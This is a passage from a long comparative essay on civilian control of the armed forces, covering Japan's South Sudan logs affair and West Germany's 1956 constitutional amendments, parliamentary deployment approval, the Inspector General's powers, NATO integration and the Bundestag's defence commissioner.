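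Bad filing is an even less plausible explanation for the unexecuted search order. Officials are allowed to object to an order. In 1960 Defence Minister Akagi talked Prime Minister Kishi out of using the SDF against the huge demonstrations over the security treaty with the United States. Miyamoto thinks civilian control worked then because Kishi's advisers gave him calm advice, even though Kishi, the commander-in-chief, did not get his way. The official on the Joint Staff, however, seems simply not to have carried out Inada's order. Nishida himself grants that if officials disobeyed because they thought little of Inada, who had shown little grasp of security matters, civilian control could have been in "a real crisis".

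Civilian control therefore does seem to have failed over the South Sudan logs, though in a limited way and as much through civilians as through officers. Mitsuya was a different kind of failure. The officers had no power to carry out their plan, and the Diet found out about it and stopped them from pretending that the matter was purely military. But the Diet could not make the government show it the document.

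Earlier punishments had also discouraged openness in the SDF. In 1965 the government disciplined staff because a secret study had leaked, and in 1978 Kurisu lost his post for speaking too openly about a real gap in the law. A careful officer in the Ground Staff Office in 2016 could easily have concluded that disclosure was riskier for a career than silence. The resignations of 2017 showed that concealment could also damage careers, but they came only after the press and the LDP kept asking questions.

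Ministers have few ways to check what their staff tell them. According to Kashiwagi's article, Yamanaka Sadanori, a defence minister in the 1970s, once drove out to inspect a unit without warning, and officers complained that "it wasn't nice" of him. SDF inspections at the time were normally announced in advance and covered places chosen beforehand, so they were almost ceremonial.

The careless record-keeping that Nishida criticises ultimately benefited the public, because the Ground Staff Office could clear its server but could not retrieve the copies people had already saved. If the staff had followed the rules on destroying logs, the ministry's answer to Fuse would have been true without anyone having to break a rule to make it true.

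## West Germany's 1956 amendments and the parliamentary army

In 1956 West Germany's parliament amended the Basic Law to provide for a new army. The amendments put the army under a minister's command, limited which rights its soldiers could lose, and gave parliament the power to demand documents like the Mitsuya study, which the Diet could not make Japan's government hand over in 1965. The idea of a "parliamentary army" became law in 1994, when the Federal Constitutional Court inferred from these amendments and other rules that the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends soldiers into an armed operation.

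### Why the government needed the opposition

Amending the Basic Law takes two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. In February 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's coalition had enough votes to do this without the Social Democrats (SPD), who voted against. The amendment, passed by 334 votes to 144, gave parliament the power to legislate on defence and conscription (Menzenbach, Netterscheidt et al., *Änderungen des Grundgesetzes seit 1949*, 2009).

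Two years later Adenauer could no longer rely on those votes. The GB/BHE, a party of refugees and expellees, had left his coalition. The Free Democrats (FDP) had just split; sixteen deputies had left the party's group, and the rest had gone into opposition. Without the SPD, Adenauer would have needed almost every vote from both parties.

Richard Jaeger, the Christian Social deputy who chaired the Defence Committee, wanted more than a narrow majority. In the debate of 6 March, printed in the Bundestag's *132. Sitzung* (1956), he argued that most parties had voted for the Basic Law, so all of them should vote for its rules on the army, and that the army must not belong to one coalition.

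The SPD still opposed rearmament. Its speaker, Wilhelm Mellies, said that the parties had not agreed on defence at all, and that his party was voting for the amendments because the army already existed and must not again become a state within the state. In return, the SPD got a Defence Committee with powers of inquiry, a defence commissioner to investigate on parliament's behalf, and a short list of the rights that soldiers could lose. Most of Jaeger's group had serious doubts about the commissioner but accepted the post to get an agreement.

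The SPD also secured a last-minute change to Article 87a. The committee's draft began by stating that the Federation sets up the forces needed for defence. On an SPD motion, the Bundestag replaced this with wording that mentioned the forces only in a rule about the budget, so the party did not have to vote for a sentence authorising an army it had opposed. The Basic Law did not state explicitly that the Federation establishes armed forces for defence until 1968.

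The opposition tried and failed to give the Bundestag the power to vote no confidence in the defence minister alone. The Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, and it cannot remove individual ministers. Alfred Gille of the GB/BHE proposed an exception for the minister in charge of 500,000 soldiers. He said that six ministers then had no parliamentary group behind them, and that the defence minister could have been one of them. Adolf Arndt of the SPD feared a "chancellor's army" and wanted the minister to need the minority's trust as well as the majority's.

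Jaeger replied that such a rule would make the defence minister the weakest member of the cabinet, because a general who disliked an order might delay carrying it out and wait for the next vote. He argued that if a chancellor kept a minister after a serious mistake, deputies should hold the chancellor responsible.

Weimar's experience gives Gille's proposal little support. The Reichstag could remove individual ministers, yet Gessler kept his post after the scandal of 1926, and Schleicher, not the Reichstag, pushed out Groener. Deputies in Bonn also found another way to remove a minister. In 1962 Defence Minister Franz Josef Strauss misled the Bundestag about his part in the arrest of a journalist from the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The FDP, by then back in the coalition, withdrew its ministers, and Strauss had to leave office. This worked because Adenauer needed the FDP, whereas a chancellor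 whose own party had a majority could have kept Strauss.

Sources give different dates for the amendments. The Bundestag passed them on 6 March 1956 by 390 votes to 20, the president signed them on 19 March, the government published them on 21 March, and they took effect the next day. The Bundestag's *Historical development*, a page on the defence commissioner, gives 16 March, which may be the day the Bundesrat consented.

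### What each article was meant to prevent

**Command (Articles 65a and 115b).** The defence minister holds command authority over the armed forces. Elisabeth Schwarzhaupt wrote in the legal committee's report, *Zweiter Schriftlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für Rechtswesen und Verfassungsrecht* (1956), that supreme command as it existed under the empire and Weimar could not survive in a parliamentary democracy, so the committee divided it. The president kept ceremony, pardons and the appointment of officers, parliament kept lawmaking, and the power to give orders went to a minister in a government answerable to parliament. The article uses two German words for command, *Befehls- und Kommandogewalt*, to make clear that no military command exists outside the minister's authority.

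This corrects the first fault of the imperial order, which was that military command lay outside the cabinet. It also closes the route Schleicher had used to reach Hindenburg. The FDP wanted the president as commander, with the chancellor countersigning his orders, an arrangement very close to Weimar's. Its speaker, Erich Mende, worried that dividing the old powers among three people would not work in practice.

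Once a state of defence begins, command passes to the chancellor, so that one person makes all the main decisions. The 1956 amendments put this rule in Article 65a, and a 1968 amendment moved it to Article 115b. In imperial Germany, the chancellor had no say in wartime operations.

Article 87a requires the budget to show how many soldiers the forces have and the main lines of their organisation. This addresses the third fault, parliament's lack of information and of control over spending, and it would have made the Black Reichswehr unconstitutional. But Weimar also had a legal limit on the number of soldiers, and publishing the number helps only if somebody can check it.

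**The Defence Committee (Article 45a).** That job belongs mainly to the Defence Committee, which the Bundestag must appoint. Under the 1956 rules, the committee kept working between one parliament and the next. It can question witnesses and demand files as a committee of inquiry does, and it must open an inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one, so an opposition party can start an investigation that the government's majority does not want. However, the committee meets in private, and no other committee of inquiry may deal with defence. Schwarzhaupt notes that it does not have to report its findings unless the full Bundestag asks.

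The committee used these powers after an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized, and the bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians. The defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, at first denied that civilians had died. In November the newspaper *Bild* reported that the ministry had held evidence of civilian deaths. Jung, who had since moved to another ministry, resigned. His successor as defence minister dismissed the most senior general and a state secretary for withholding reports from him.

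The committee opened its inquiry only then. The inquiry lasted until 2011, and the government and opposition drew different conclusions from it. As with the South Sudan logs, the press had forced the first disclosures. But unlike the Diet in 1965, the deputies could then call the people involved and read the files.

**The civilian administration (Article 87b).** A separate federal administration handles the forces' personnel matters and immediate supplies. Taking both tasks away from the military command makes it harder for an officer corps to choose its own members (the fourth fault) or run secret funds like Captain Lohmann's. The administration and the forces report separately to the same minister, so the administration's officials do not come between him and his generals, as those of Japan's Internal Bureau once did. The separation is less strict now that soldiers also work in the procurement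 office.

The fourth fault also included officers judging one another. Another article lets the Federation create military criminal courts and puts these courts under the justice minister. In peacetime they may try only soldiers serving abroad or aboard warships. Germany has never set up such courts.

Article 17a lists the basic rights that a law may restrict for soldiers: free expression, assembly, and petitions submitted jointly with others. The first drafts of 1954 had copied the Weimar constitution's clause, which let ordinary laws restrict soldiers' basic rights in general terms, but the committees replaced it with this list. The majority included assembly only so that soldiers could be kept away from meetings in a crisis. Soldiers keep the right to vote, which they did not have in the Reichswehr, and the rights to join associations and to complain individually.

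The drafters thought that a soldier who remained a citizen would be less likely to belong to a closed military world with its own loyalties. The article therefore addresses the fifth fault, obedience to a person instead of to law, only indirectly. The drafters also reworded Article 1 to make clear that basic rights bind the army as they bind every other authority.

### The limits of 1968

In 1956 the legal committee did not have time to decide when soldiers could act inside the country. It added a provisional article that barred any use of the army in an internal emergency until a further constitutional amendment set the conditions. This ruled out a repeat of Papen's action against Prussia in July 1932.

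The amendment came on 30 May 1968, when a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats passed the emergency laws by 384 votes to 100. The educational publisher Klett counts 53 Social Democrats among the coalition's dissenters. Apart from defence, the new Article 87a allows the army to do only what the Basic Law expressly permits. The army may help the police against organised, armed insurgents only if the insurgents threaten the existence or democratic order of the country or a state and the police are not strong enough. The government must end the deployment if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it. Another article covers help in disasters, under which soldiers have often filled sandbags.

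The 1968 amendment also raised the threshold for declaring a state of defence. Under the 1956 text, the Bundestag alone decided. Now the government must request the declaration, and the Bundestag must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, with the Bundesrat's consent.

These limits still matter. In November 2025, after many drone sightings over airports and barracks, the cabinet approved a bill to let soldiers shoot drones down in support of the police.

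### The ruling of 12 July 1994

The phrase "apart from defence" also left it unclear whether German soldiers could fight abroad except to defend Germany or its allies. Cold War governments generally said they could not. After reunification, Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government began sending them abroad anyway. From 1992, German ships in the Adriatic helped monitor the embargo against Yugoslavia, and in 1993 German crew members flew in NATO's AWACS radar aircraft to enforce a flight ban over Bosnia. About 1,700 soldiers went to Somalia with the United Nations. The SPD took the government to the Constitutional Court, as did the FDP over the AWACS flights, although it was part of the government.

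The court first held that such missions could be lawful. Article 24, in the Basic Law since 1949, lets Germany join a "system of mutual collective security". The judges reasoned that this permission also covered the tasks that usually come with membership, including armed ones. Article 87a, added later, was not meant to remove that permission. The United Nations qualified as such a system, and NATO could too.

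No article of the Basic Law expressly requires the Bundestag to approve a mission abroad, but the judges inferred this requirement from several rules together: Weimar's requirement of an act of parliament for war, the Bundestag's role in declaring a state of defence, and the provisions on the Defence Committee, the commissioner and the budget. In their view, these showed that the Basic Law did not leave the army to the executive alone. The government therefore needed the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance, for any armed deployment, and it had infringed the Bundestag's rights in all three cases by acting without it.

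The Bundestag can approve a mission by simple majority. It can also refuse one, but it cannot order one. In an emergency the government may act first, provided it seeks approval at once and withdraws the soldiers if the Bundestag refuses. The judges split four to four on whether the government had stretched the NATO treaty without parliament's approval, so that complaint failed.

Schwarzhaupt's report supports the consent rule, which critics have called an invention of the court, more than the text alone does. She wrote that the rule on declaring a state of defence was mainly for deciding whether an obligation to an ally had arisen. So the drafters of 1956 expected the Bundestag to vote before Germany joined an ally's war. They were certainly not thinking about missions like the one in Somalia, but the court extended that expectation to smaller missions.

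### The Participation Act and urgent missions

The court left the details to parliament, which did not legislate them until 2005. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act, soldiers need a mandate from the Bundestag if they are involved in armed operations or are expected to be. Planning and preparation do not require a mandate, nor does humanitarian aid by soldiers who carry weapons only to protect themselves. The government's request must state the task, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it.

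The act has a simplified procedure for minor missions, such as sending a reconnaissance team or a few officers to serve on a United Nations staff. The government sends its request to the leaders of the parliamentary groups and to leading members of the foreign and defence committees, with a copy to all deputies. Unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of the members ask for a debate within seven days, the Bundestag counts as having agreed. The government can extend an unchanged mandate in the same way. The act also gives the Bundestag a right of recall, so it can withdraw its consent at any time.

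Early in 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, German crews flew in AWACS aircraft that guarded Turkey. The government called the flights routine and did not seek the Bundestag's approval. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that it should have, because there were concrete reasons to expect fighting. The court added that judges can fully review whether such reasons exist, so a government cannot avoid a vote by describing a mission as harmless.

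The other case began in February 2011, when two military transport aircraft with armed soldiers aboard flew 132 people out of the Libyan desert. The government never asked for the Bundestag's consent. The court accepted this in 2015 because a vote can no longer influence a mission that ended before the Bundestag could have dealt with it. The government must still inform the deputies promptly and fully. The Bundeswehr's *Mission and Tasks* describes the resulting rule that the government must submit an urgent mission to the Bundestag at the earliest possible time if it is still running. This applied to the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Soldiers began flying people out on 16 August, and the Bundestag consented on 25 August, the day before the last German evacuation flights.

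### One deployment from request to vote

The European Union's naval mission in the Red Sea followed the normal procedure. In early 2024 the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking merchant ships. The frigate *Hessen* left Wilhelmshaven on 8 February, before the Bundestag had voted on the mission. The act allows this because sailing towards a region is only preparation.

In mid-February the cabinet asked for a mandate for up to 700 soldiers until 28 February 2025. After a first debate, the Bundestag referred the request to the Foreign Affairs Committee, which leads on mandates. The Defence Committee and others gave their opinions, and the Budget Committee looked at the cost. On 23 February the Bundestag approved the request by 538 votes to 31. Four days later the *Hessen* shot down two drones. Because the mandate had an end date, the government had to ask the Bundestag for an extension early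 in 2025.

The process took about a week and shows how much the government settles beforehand. Refusal would have been embarrassing because a warship was already on its way and allies were expecting it. Deputies who wanted a lower limit or a smaller area could object only by voting against the whole deployment.

### Can allies rely on a parliament?

Allies who share equipment with Germany have reason to worry about the need for the Bundestag's consent. Germans have made up about a third of the AWACS crews, and NATO cannot easily replace them during a crisis. A commission on the problem, led by former defence minister Volker Rühe, recommended in 2015 keeping the consent rule but defining deployments more clearly and giving Germans in allied headquarters more freedom. It also proposed a yearly report to the Bundestag on the shared forces that allies depend on, so that deputies would know the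 consequences of refusing consent. The coalition introduced a bill, but the Bundestag never passed it.

The voting record is reassuring for allies, because the Bundestag has apparently never rejected a government's request to deploy troops in well over a hundred votes, including extensions. The closest vote was in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on troops for the American-led campaign after 11 September with a vote of confidence in himself and won by 336 to 326. That margin understates support for the mission, because many opposition deputies supported it but voted against Schröder.

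When Germany has disappointed its allies, the government has usually been responsible, rather than the Bundestag. In 2011, for example, the cabinet kept Germany out of the air campaign in Libya and withdrew German crews from the AWACS aircraft there.

This record could also mean that consent is a formality. It is hard to tell, because governments do not propose missions they expect parliament to reject, and nobody counts the missions they never propose. Coalition deputies also bargain over a mission's limits before the cabinet submits the mandate to parliament. The rule probably restrains governments mainly before the vote, by making them explain a mission, limit it and defend it again each year, and does less to stop a mission that a chancellor strongly wants.

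A sudden attack on an ally would be a harder test of the Bundestag's control over deployments. Germany is building up a brigade in Lithuania, with about 5,000 soldiers and civilian staff planned by 2027. Stationing it there needs no mandate because nobody expects imminent fighting. If Russia attacked, the soldiers could defend themselves immediately, and the government could use the emergency rule to act before a vote. The Bundestag could still end the deployment afterwards, so allies have to trust that it would let the troops stay.

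### Money and conscription since 2025

In March 2025 parliament exempted defence and related security spending above one per cent of national output from the Basic Law's limit on borrowing. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206. It acted before the newly elected Bundestag took over because parties there that opposed the change or wanted different terms could have blocked a two-thirds majority.

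The Bundestag must still vote on the budget every year, and its budget committee must still approve each military purchase above 25 million euros. But deputies no longer have to weigh military spending against civilian spending in the same way, and the committee has far more to review. In December 2025 it approved about thirty projects worth some 50 billion euros in one sitting. A committee can hardly examine so much closely, so its practical control has weakened more than its formal power.

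The Bundestag kept more control over conscription, which Germany suspended in 2011, than it has over missions abroad. Under the military service law that took effect in January 2026, men born in 2008 or later must fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but service remains voluntary. The cabinet's draft of August 2025 would have let the government start compulsory call-ups by decree with the Bundestag's consent, while some Christian Democrats wanted call-ups to begin automatically if too few people volunteered. The Bundestag rejected both ideas. If there are too few volunteers, call-ups can begin only after it passes a new law. Deputies can amend such a law line by line, which they cannot do with a mandate for a mission abroad.

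## No independent general staff, and integration into NATO

The Basic Law puts the defence minister in command but does not specify how to organise the officers below him. The founders of the Bundeswehr chose not to re-create the general staff, which had dominated the German army for much of the previous century.

### What a general staff had been

The Prussian General Staff, which served the whole German army after 1871, prepared war plans in peacetime and directed operations in war. It recruited the best graduates of a war academy in Berlin and rotated them between its own offices and corps and division staffs, so senior commanders usually had one of its members beside them. From 1866 its chief could send operational orders directly to the armies, and from 1883 he could report to the monarch without going through the war minister. The officers who wrote the war plans therefore also advised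 the monarch on using them, and hardly anyone outside the General Staff had the training or the documents to check their advice. In the 1920s the Truppenamt covertly continued this work.

In West Germany, NATO headquarters planned for war, the minister commanded, and the most senior soldier, the Inspector General, only gave advice. The chiefs of the army, air force and navy ran departments inside the ministry. Molt (2007), in *Von der Wehrmacht zur Bundeswehr*, describes this as a choice of inspectors instead of a high command. According to a summary by the German defence ministry (BMVg), *The directives on the top-level structure*, the Inspector General was at first outside the chain of command. He ranked with the service chiefs but, unlike them, had no area of responsibility of his own.

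Schleicher's career had shown that keeping the top soldier out of the chain of command would not be enough by itself. He had gained influence through the president, and Article 65a had closed that route as well.

The Bundeswehr kept general staff training. It sends selected officers to its staff college in Hamburg, and they then serve in headquarters under the local commander, with no separate chain of command. Ulrich de Maizière, who ran the college from 1962 and became Inspector General in 1966, had trained for the general staff before 1945, according to a note in the journal APuZ (1976).

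### The generals' crisis of 1966

De Maizière became Inspector General because his predecessor, Heinz Trettner, had resigned. The air force chief, Werner Panitzki, asked to retire on 12 August 1966. Trettner did the same the next day, and a third general, Pape, followed on 14 August.

Trettner objected to a decree of 1 August that let a public service union recruit in barracks, and above all to officials issuing it without him. Panitzki's complaint was about the Starfighter, an American-designed jet, although Time's *I'm All Right, Hans* attributes his resignation to the union decree too. The air force had lost about 60 Starfighters in crashes, and he said the ministry had delayed or rejected his proposals for dealing with the problem.

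In a Bundestag debate on 21 September, Helmut Schmidt of the SPD described how the ministry had issued the union decree (Deutscher Bundestag, *57. Sitzung*, 1966). The defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, had signed it although no official had initialled it. The official responsible told the Defence Committee that he had not consulted the military side because everyone knew that doing so was pointless. Somebody added a paragraph after the minister had signed, and the ministry sent the text overnight to every company in the Bundeswehr. In one department alone, 60 civilian officials had the right to send such messages.

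Panitzki's evidence was more serious. In 1965 the air force's leaders had internally described the crashes as worrying, but in January 1966 the ministry began its report to the Defence Committee by calling public unease about them unfounded. The chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, then summoned Panitzki to brief him, with a state secretary (the ministry's top civil servant) in the room. Panitzki said afterwards that he had kept to the ministry's line out of loyalty.

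Schmidt also called the position of the state secretary, Karl Gumbel, unconstitutional, because von Hassel let Gumbel exercise command when he was away. Schmidt argued that only another minister could stand in for von Hassel, because command had to stay with somebody politically responsible. He did not accuse von Hassel of disobeying the constitution, but said that he had let Gumbel overrun him.

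Schmidt wanted von Hassel dismissed, so his account is partisan, but much of it came from testimony that members of all parties had heard. Officers had also held back information. According to the Press (1966), von Hassel told about 30 generals and admirals that officers had stopped three reports on flight safety before they reached him or Panitzki.

In the Bundestag, von Hassel denied that the generals had revolted. He said that civilian control belonged to parliament and the minister, and that an official who thought his job was to control soldiers was in the wrong post. He planned to propose that a cabinet colleague take command in his absence. He also wanted an unbroken chain of command from company commanders up to the Inspector General, who would act on the minister's behalf. Panitzki's successor, Johannes Steinhoff, got a manager for the Starfighter under his own authority.

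The generals had asked to leave, and Schmidt, for the opposition, agreed with von Hassel that nobody had challenged the government's authority. The Spectator's (1966) description of the affair as a failed coup is therefore hard to defend. Schmidt did criticise Panitzki for attacking the minister in the press while still in service. In Japan in 1912 the army minister's resignation had brought down the cabinet, whereas von Hassel replaced his generals within weeks and stayed in office until Erhard's government fell later in 1966.

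The problem in Bonn was closer to Japan's bureaucratic control of the military. Schmidt traced it to Adenauer's chancellery, which had placed its own officials in the new defense ministry to balance the officers. The Basic Law had kept command from the generals, but a civil servant was exercising part of it, and the chancellor and the Bundestag were receiving a softened account of why pilots were dying.

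### How the Inspector General gained command

Schmidt became defence minister in 1969 and issued the first decree on the Inspector General's powers the next year. Later ministers extended them.

| Decree | Inspector General's position |
|---|---|
| Blankenese, 1970 | Answers to the minister for the overall concept of the Bundeswehr; has authority over the service chiefs as a senior department head in the ministry |
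| Berlin, 2005 | Can issue directives on running operations, planning the forces and keeping them ready |
| Dresden, 2012 | Becomes the superior of all soldiers and takes control of operations; the service chiefs move out of the ministry |
| Osnabrück, 2024 | Has the armed forces under him "in every respect"; a new operational command works within his guidelines |

Most of these changes happened because missions abroad had to be run from Germany. Von Hassel's unbroken chain of command did not exist until 2012, when the army's chief came under the Inspector General for the first time.

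The Inspector General now plans operations, commands the forces and advises the government. On paper, this is more authority than the old chief of the General Staff had in peacetime, when the generals commanding the army corps answered directly to the emperor. The BMVg's *Osnabrücker Erlass* (2024) still gives the minister the final decision on operations abroad, the basic structure of the Bundeswehr, and any personnel matters he chooses to keep. Soldiers who work in the ministry have only the minister, or his deputy, as their military superior. The civilian administration is responsible for personnel and procurement. The Inspector General can bring the service chiefs together in a council, but the council has no formal power to make decisions.

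The defense minister can also easily replace the Inspector General. Boris Pistorius, who signed the 2024 decree, replaced one about two months after taking office in 2023. This is probably the biggest difference from the old system, in which Hindenburg and Ludendorff could force out a chancellor by threatening to resign.

Germany's operational command opened in April 2025, a few weeks after Japan's. Its commander can give the service chiefs orders on planning operations and using forces, while they remain responsible for their soldiers' training and discipline. The minister's chief military adviser is also the operational commander's superior, so the minister may find it harder to get a second opinion from a soldier.

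The 2024 decree also settles the dispute over who commands in the minister's absence. Contrary to Schmidt's position, a state secretary stands in. A civil servant could therefore give orders for which the minister remains answerable to the Bundestag.

### The Paris Agreements

The Inspector General's early weakness mattered less because West Germany was not supposed to fight alone. *Reversal of Policy* (Goldberg 2012) shows that when the United States decided to arm the West Germans in September 1950, after the invasion of South Korea, it did not intend to create a national German army. The plan became a European Defence Community, which would have put German units into a common European army. France's parliament rejected the treaty to create it in August 1954.

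The Paris Agreements of October 1954 replaced the European Defence Community treaty. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty, joined NATO in May 1955 and could have national forces of up to twelve army divisions and about 500,000 troops in all. In return, it accepted three kinds of restriction.

Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise did not cover using weapons that others had made. German aircraft and artillery units later trained to deliver American nuclear warheads, which American soldiers guarded.

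Second, West Germany could not build long-range missiles, strategic bombers or larger warships unless NATO's supreme commander in Europe requested it and two-thirds of the Western European Union's council agreed. The union, a defence pact between West Germany, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries, had an agency to inspect its members' arms. The union gradually relaxed the limits and dropped the last ones on conventional weapons in the 1980s.

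Third, the members put their forces on the European mainland under NATO's supreme commander, except those that NATO agreed should stay under national command. He decided where to station the assigned units after consulting their governments, and nobody could move them or use them in operations within his area without his consent.

The Treaty of Versailles had also limited Germany's army and weapons, and German ministers had helped to evade those limits. Adenauer's government had much less reason to evade the postwar terms. It had negotiated them, it got allied protection in exchange, and the rule on NATO command applied to its partners too.

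### What NATO commanded and what stayed national

NATO commanded only part of the Bundeswehr in peacetime. The defence minister kept control of appointments, discipline, training and supply. NATO headquarters wrote the war plans and checked whether units were ready, but most divisions would have come under NATO's operational command only after governments had raised the alert. The main exception was air defence, which worked under NATO even in peacetime because it had to react within minutes.

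The territorial army, which guarded the rear and helped allied troops move and resupply, stayed under national command. The Bundeswehr's *The History of the German Army* mentions two home defence brigades that did not come under NATO until 1982.

In a war, no German headquarters would have directed the whole German army. Its three corps were to fight in separate sectors. One, between the Dutch and the British, belonged to an army group under a British general. The other two, one between the Belgians and the Americans and one in the far south beside another American corps, belonged to an army group under an American general. German officers held senior posts in NATO's headquarters and helped to write its plans, alongside allied officers who could see what they were proposing. The government considered this arrangement necessary. Von Hassel told the Bundestag in 1966 that no European country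 of Germany's size could afford to defend itself alone, and that the forces had to be integrated before a war began.

### Did NATO matter more than the Basic Law?

Some people argue that integration into NATO, more than the Basic Law, made independent German action impossible, and this seems right for a war abroad before 1990. A chancellor who ignored the constitution would still have had no headquarters to run the war and no nuclear warheads of his own, and several hundred thousand allied soldiers were stationed on West German soil. Courts and members of parliament could only have objected to an unlawful order, but these arrangements would have made it very hard to carry out.

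Integration into NATO's command did not by itself prevent a member from acting independently. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 although it belonged to the integrated command, and France left that command in 1966. West Germany was more constrained because it was on the front line, depended on its allies to survive an attack, and had its corps scattered among theirs.

NATO also offered little protection against an army that turned on its own government. Officers seized power in Turkey in 1960 and 1980 and in Greece in 1967, and both countries remained members. Integration left the Basic Law and the ministry's own rules to determine who advised the chancellor, whether the Bundestag could see the files, and when soldiers could act inside the country. In 1966 it did nothing to get Panitzki's warnings to the chancellor.

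The balance changed after reunification. In the 1990 treaty that restored its full sovereignty, Germany accepted a ceiling of 370,000 soldiers and gave up possessing, as well as making, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But army planners now wanted to be able to command the army nationally, and in 2001 the Bundeswehr opened a headquarters near Potsdam for missions abroad. Integration also went further in some respects, as Germany formed joint corps with the United States in 1993 and the Netherlands in 1995.

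Germany had already shown that it could act alone on a small scale. In March 1997 its soldiers flew about 100 people out of Tirana, the Albanian capital, and exchanged fire with gunmen during the evacuation. The Bundestag consented afterwards. The need for its consent now restrains operations like this more than NATO does. It is still hard to imagine Germany fighting a large war without allies, though mostly for political and practical reasons.

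The present build-up could weaken the external restraint further. In 2025 the government set a goal of about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, well below the ceiling set in 1990. Under the 2024 Osnabrück decree, Germany is to be the backbone of deterrence in Europe, and a reorganisation paper by the BMVg (2025) lists stronger military and strategic leadership among the ministry's main tasks. The BMVg's *Entbürokratisierungs- und Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) still builds on the decree and calls for keeping strategic, operational and tactical command separate as the forces grow.

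Inspector General Carsten Breuer is due to move to a top NATO post in 2027, according to n-tv's *Bundeswehr-Verband pocht bei Breuer-Nachfolge auf "zügige Entscheidung"* (2026). The army's chief, Christian Freuding, will succeed him in early February, according to hartpunkt's *Generalleutnant Christian Freuding wird neuer Generalinspekteur der Bundeswehr* (2026). Freuding will have far more authority than Trettner had, and the Bundeswehr depends less on its allies' headquarters than it did in Trettner's time. If Germany also acquires more of the long-range weapons and reconnaissance for which it has relied on the Americans, the minister and the Bundestag will have to provide more of the restraint that NATO once provided.

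## The Bundestag's defence commissioner

The Bundestag can question the minister and the generals, but they decide much of what it hears. The defence commissioner gives it information that does not pass through them. Soldiers can write to the commissioner without telling a superior, and the commissioner can visit any barracks without warning. The commissioner cannot give orders, so the office's influence depends on its findings and on whether anyone acts on them.

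### From Sweden to Article 45b

In the bargain of 1956, the SPD got a commissioner instead of the power to dismiss the defence minister, but the idea of a commissioner was older. Ernst Paul, an SPD deputy, had fled from the Nazis to Sweden, where an ombudsman supervised the armed forces for parliament. Late in 1952 he proposed a German equivalent in the Bundestag committee preparing for rearmament, and in January 1954 a delegation went to Sweden to study the ombudsman's office. *Jahresbericht 1959* (Grolman 1960), written by the first commissioner, names Jaeger among the plan's promoters.

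Berkhan (1982), a later commissioner, writes in *The Defense Commissioner of the Bundestag of the Federal Republic of Germany* that the coalition's refusal to let parliament dismiss the minister had endangered the two-thirds majority, and that Paul's proposal made a compromise possible. Formally, the SPD got much less than it had asked for, since a commissioner can only report, while a no-confidence vote removes a minister. But a commissioner could give parliament the kind of information about the army that the Reichstag had lacked.

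Article 45b of the Basic Law provides for a commissioner "to safeguard basic rights and to assist the Bundestag in exercising parliamentary control". It leaves the details to an ordinary law, which followed in June 1957. The Bundestag elected the first commissioner, Helmut von Grolman, only in February 1959, more than three years after the Bundeswehr was founded.

### What the commissioner may do

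Under the Bundestag's *Law on the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces*, deputies elect the commissioner by secret ballot, without debate, and by a majority of all members. The commissioner serves a five-year term and can be re-elected. A commissioner may not sit in a parliament or government or hold another paid post. The Bundestag can dismiss a commissioner if the Defence Committee requests it and a majority of all Bundestag members agree. The defence minister has no role in electing or dismissing the commissioner and cannot give the commissioner instructions.

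The commissioner can demand information and files from the defence minister and everyone under him. They can refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy, and the minister or his permanent deputy must make that decision personally and explain it to the Defence Committee. Japan had no such rule in 2016, when staff held back the South Sudan logs without asking their minister. The rule is less useful if the commissioner does not know that a file exists.

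Any soldier may write to the commissioner directly, and superiors may not punish anyone for doing so. The commissioner can withhold the writer's name from the unit. Soldiers may not send joint letters, and the commissioner does not take up anonymous ones. To investigate a complaint, the commissioner can question witnesses and experts. The commissioner may also attend soldiers' trials that are closed to the public and refer cases to the authorities that start criminal or disciplinary proceedings.

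The commissioner cannot overturn a punishment or remove an officer. Berkhan explains that the office belongs to parliament, which cannot command the army either. The commissioner can act on their own initiative only when there are signs that someone has violated soldiers' basic rights or the principles of Innere Führung, the Bundeswehr's leadership doctrine. In Berkhan's view this excludes armaments, the budget and defence planning, unless the Bundestag or its Defence Committee orders an investigation. A commissioner with these powers in the 1920s would have needed parliament's instructions to examine Captain Lohmann's front companies, and parliament did not know about them.

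### From a soldier's letter to a result

In 1959 several soldiers in one company wrote separately to Grolman about their commander. On a 30-kilometre march he had made the whole company empty its water bottles because a few men had drunk without permission. During a "week of speed" he made the soldiers run everywhere in the barracks. When they were slow to line up for cleaning duty, he had them fall in and out about twenty times at a run, wearing steel helmets, and a man who had just left the sick bay had a heart attack. Soldiers who reported sick had to do extra field training while the others rested.

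Grolman sent the letters to the general commanding the corps and asked for a thorough inquiry. None of the company commander's superiors had known what was going on. The army relieved the company commander at once, passed the case to the public prosecutor and opened disciplinary proceedings.

Letters could also change the rules for other units. A soldier at an air base complained that men working shifts in air traffic control got too little to eat. Grolman inspected the kitchen and talked to other soldiers, who largely confirmed the complaint. Because there had been several similar complaints, the minister granted an extra 75 pfennigs a day for food on such duties.

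Grolman usually sent a complaint to the responsible commander, asked for a report and checked the answer. If the answer did not satisfy him, he sent the file to the next superior. In his first year, he never had to take an unresolved complaint to the Defence Committee.

The commissioner received 3,368 petitions by the end of 1959, although his office had begun work only in June. One official with two assistants handled them all. Officers sent 105, and 488 came from outside the Bundeswehr, many from soldiers' wives and parents. He made most of his visits unannounced. Only he personally had the right to make them, and the army alone had nearly 300 battalions.

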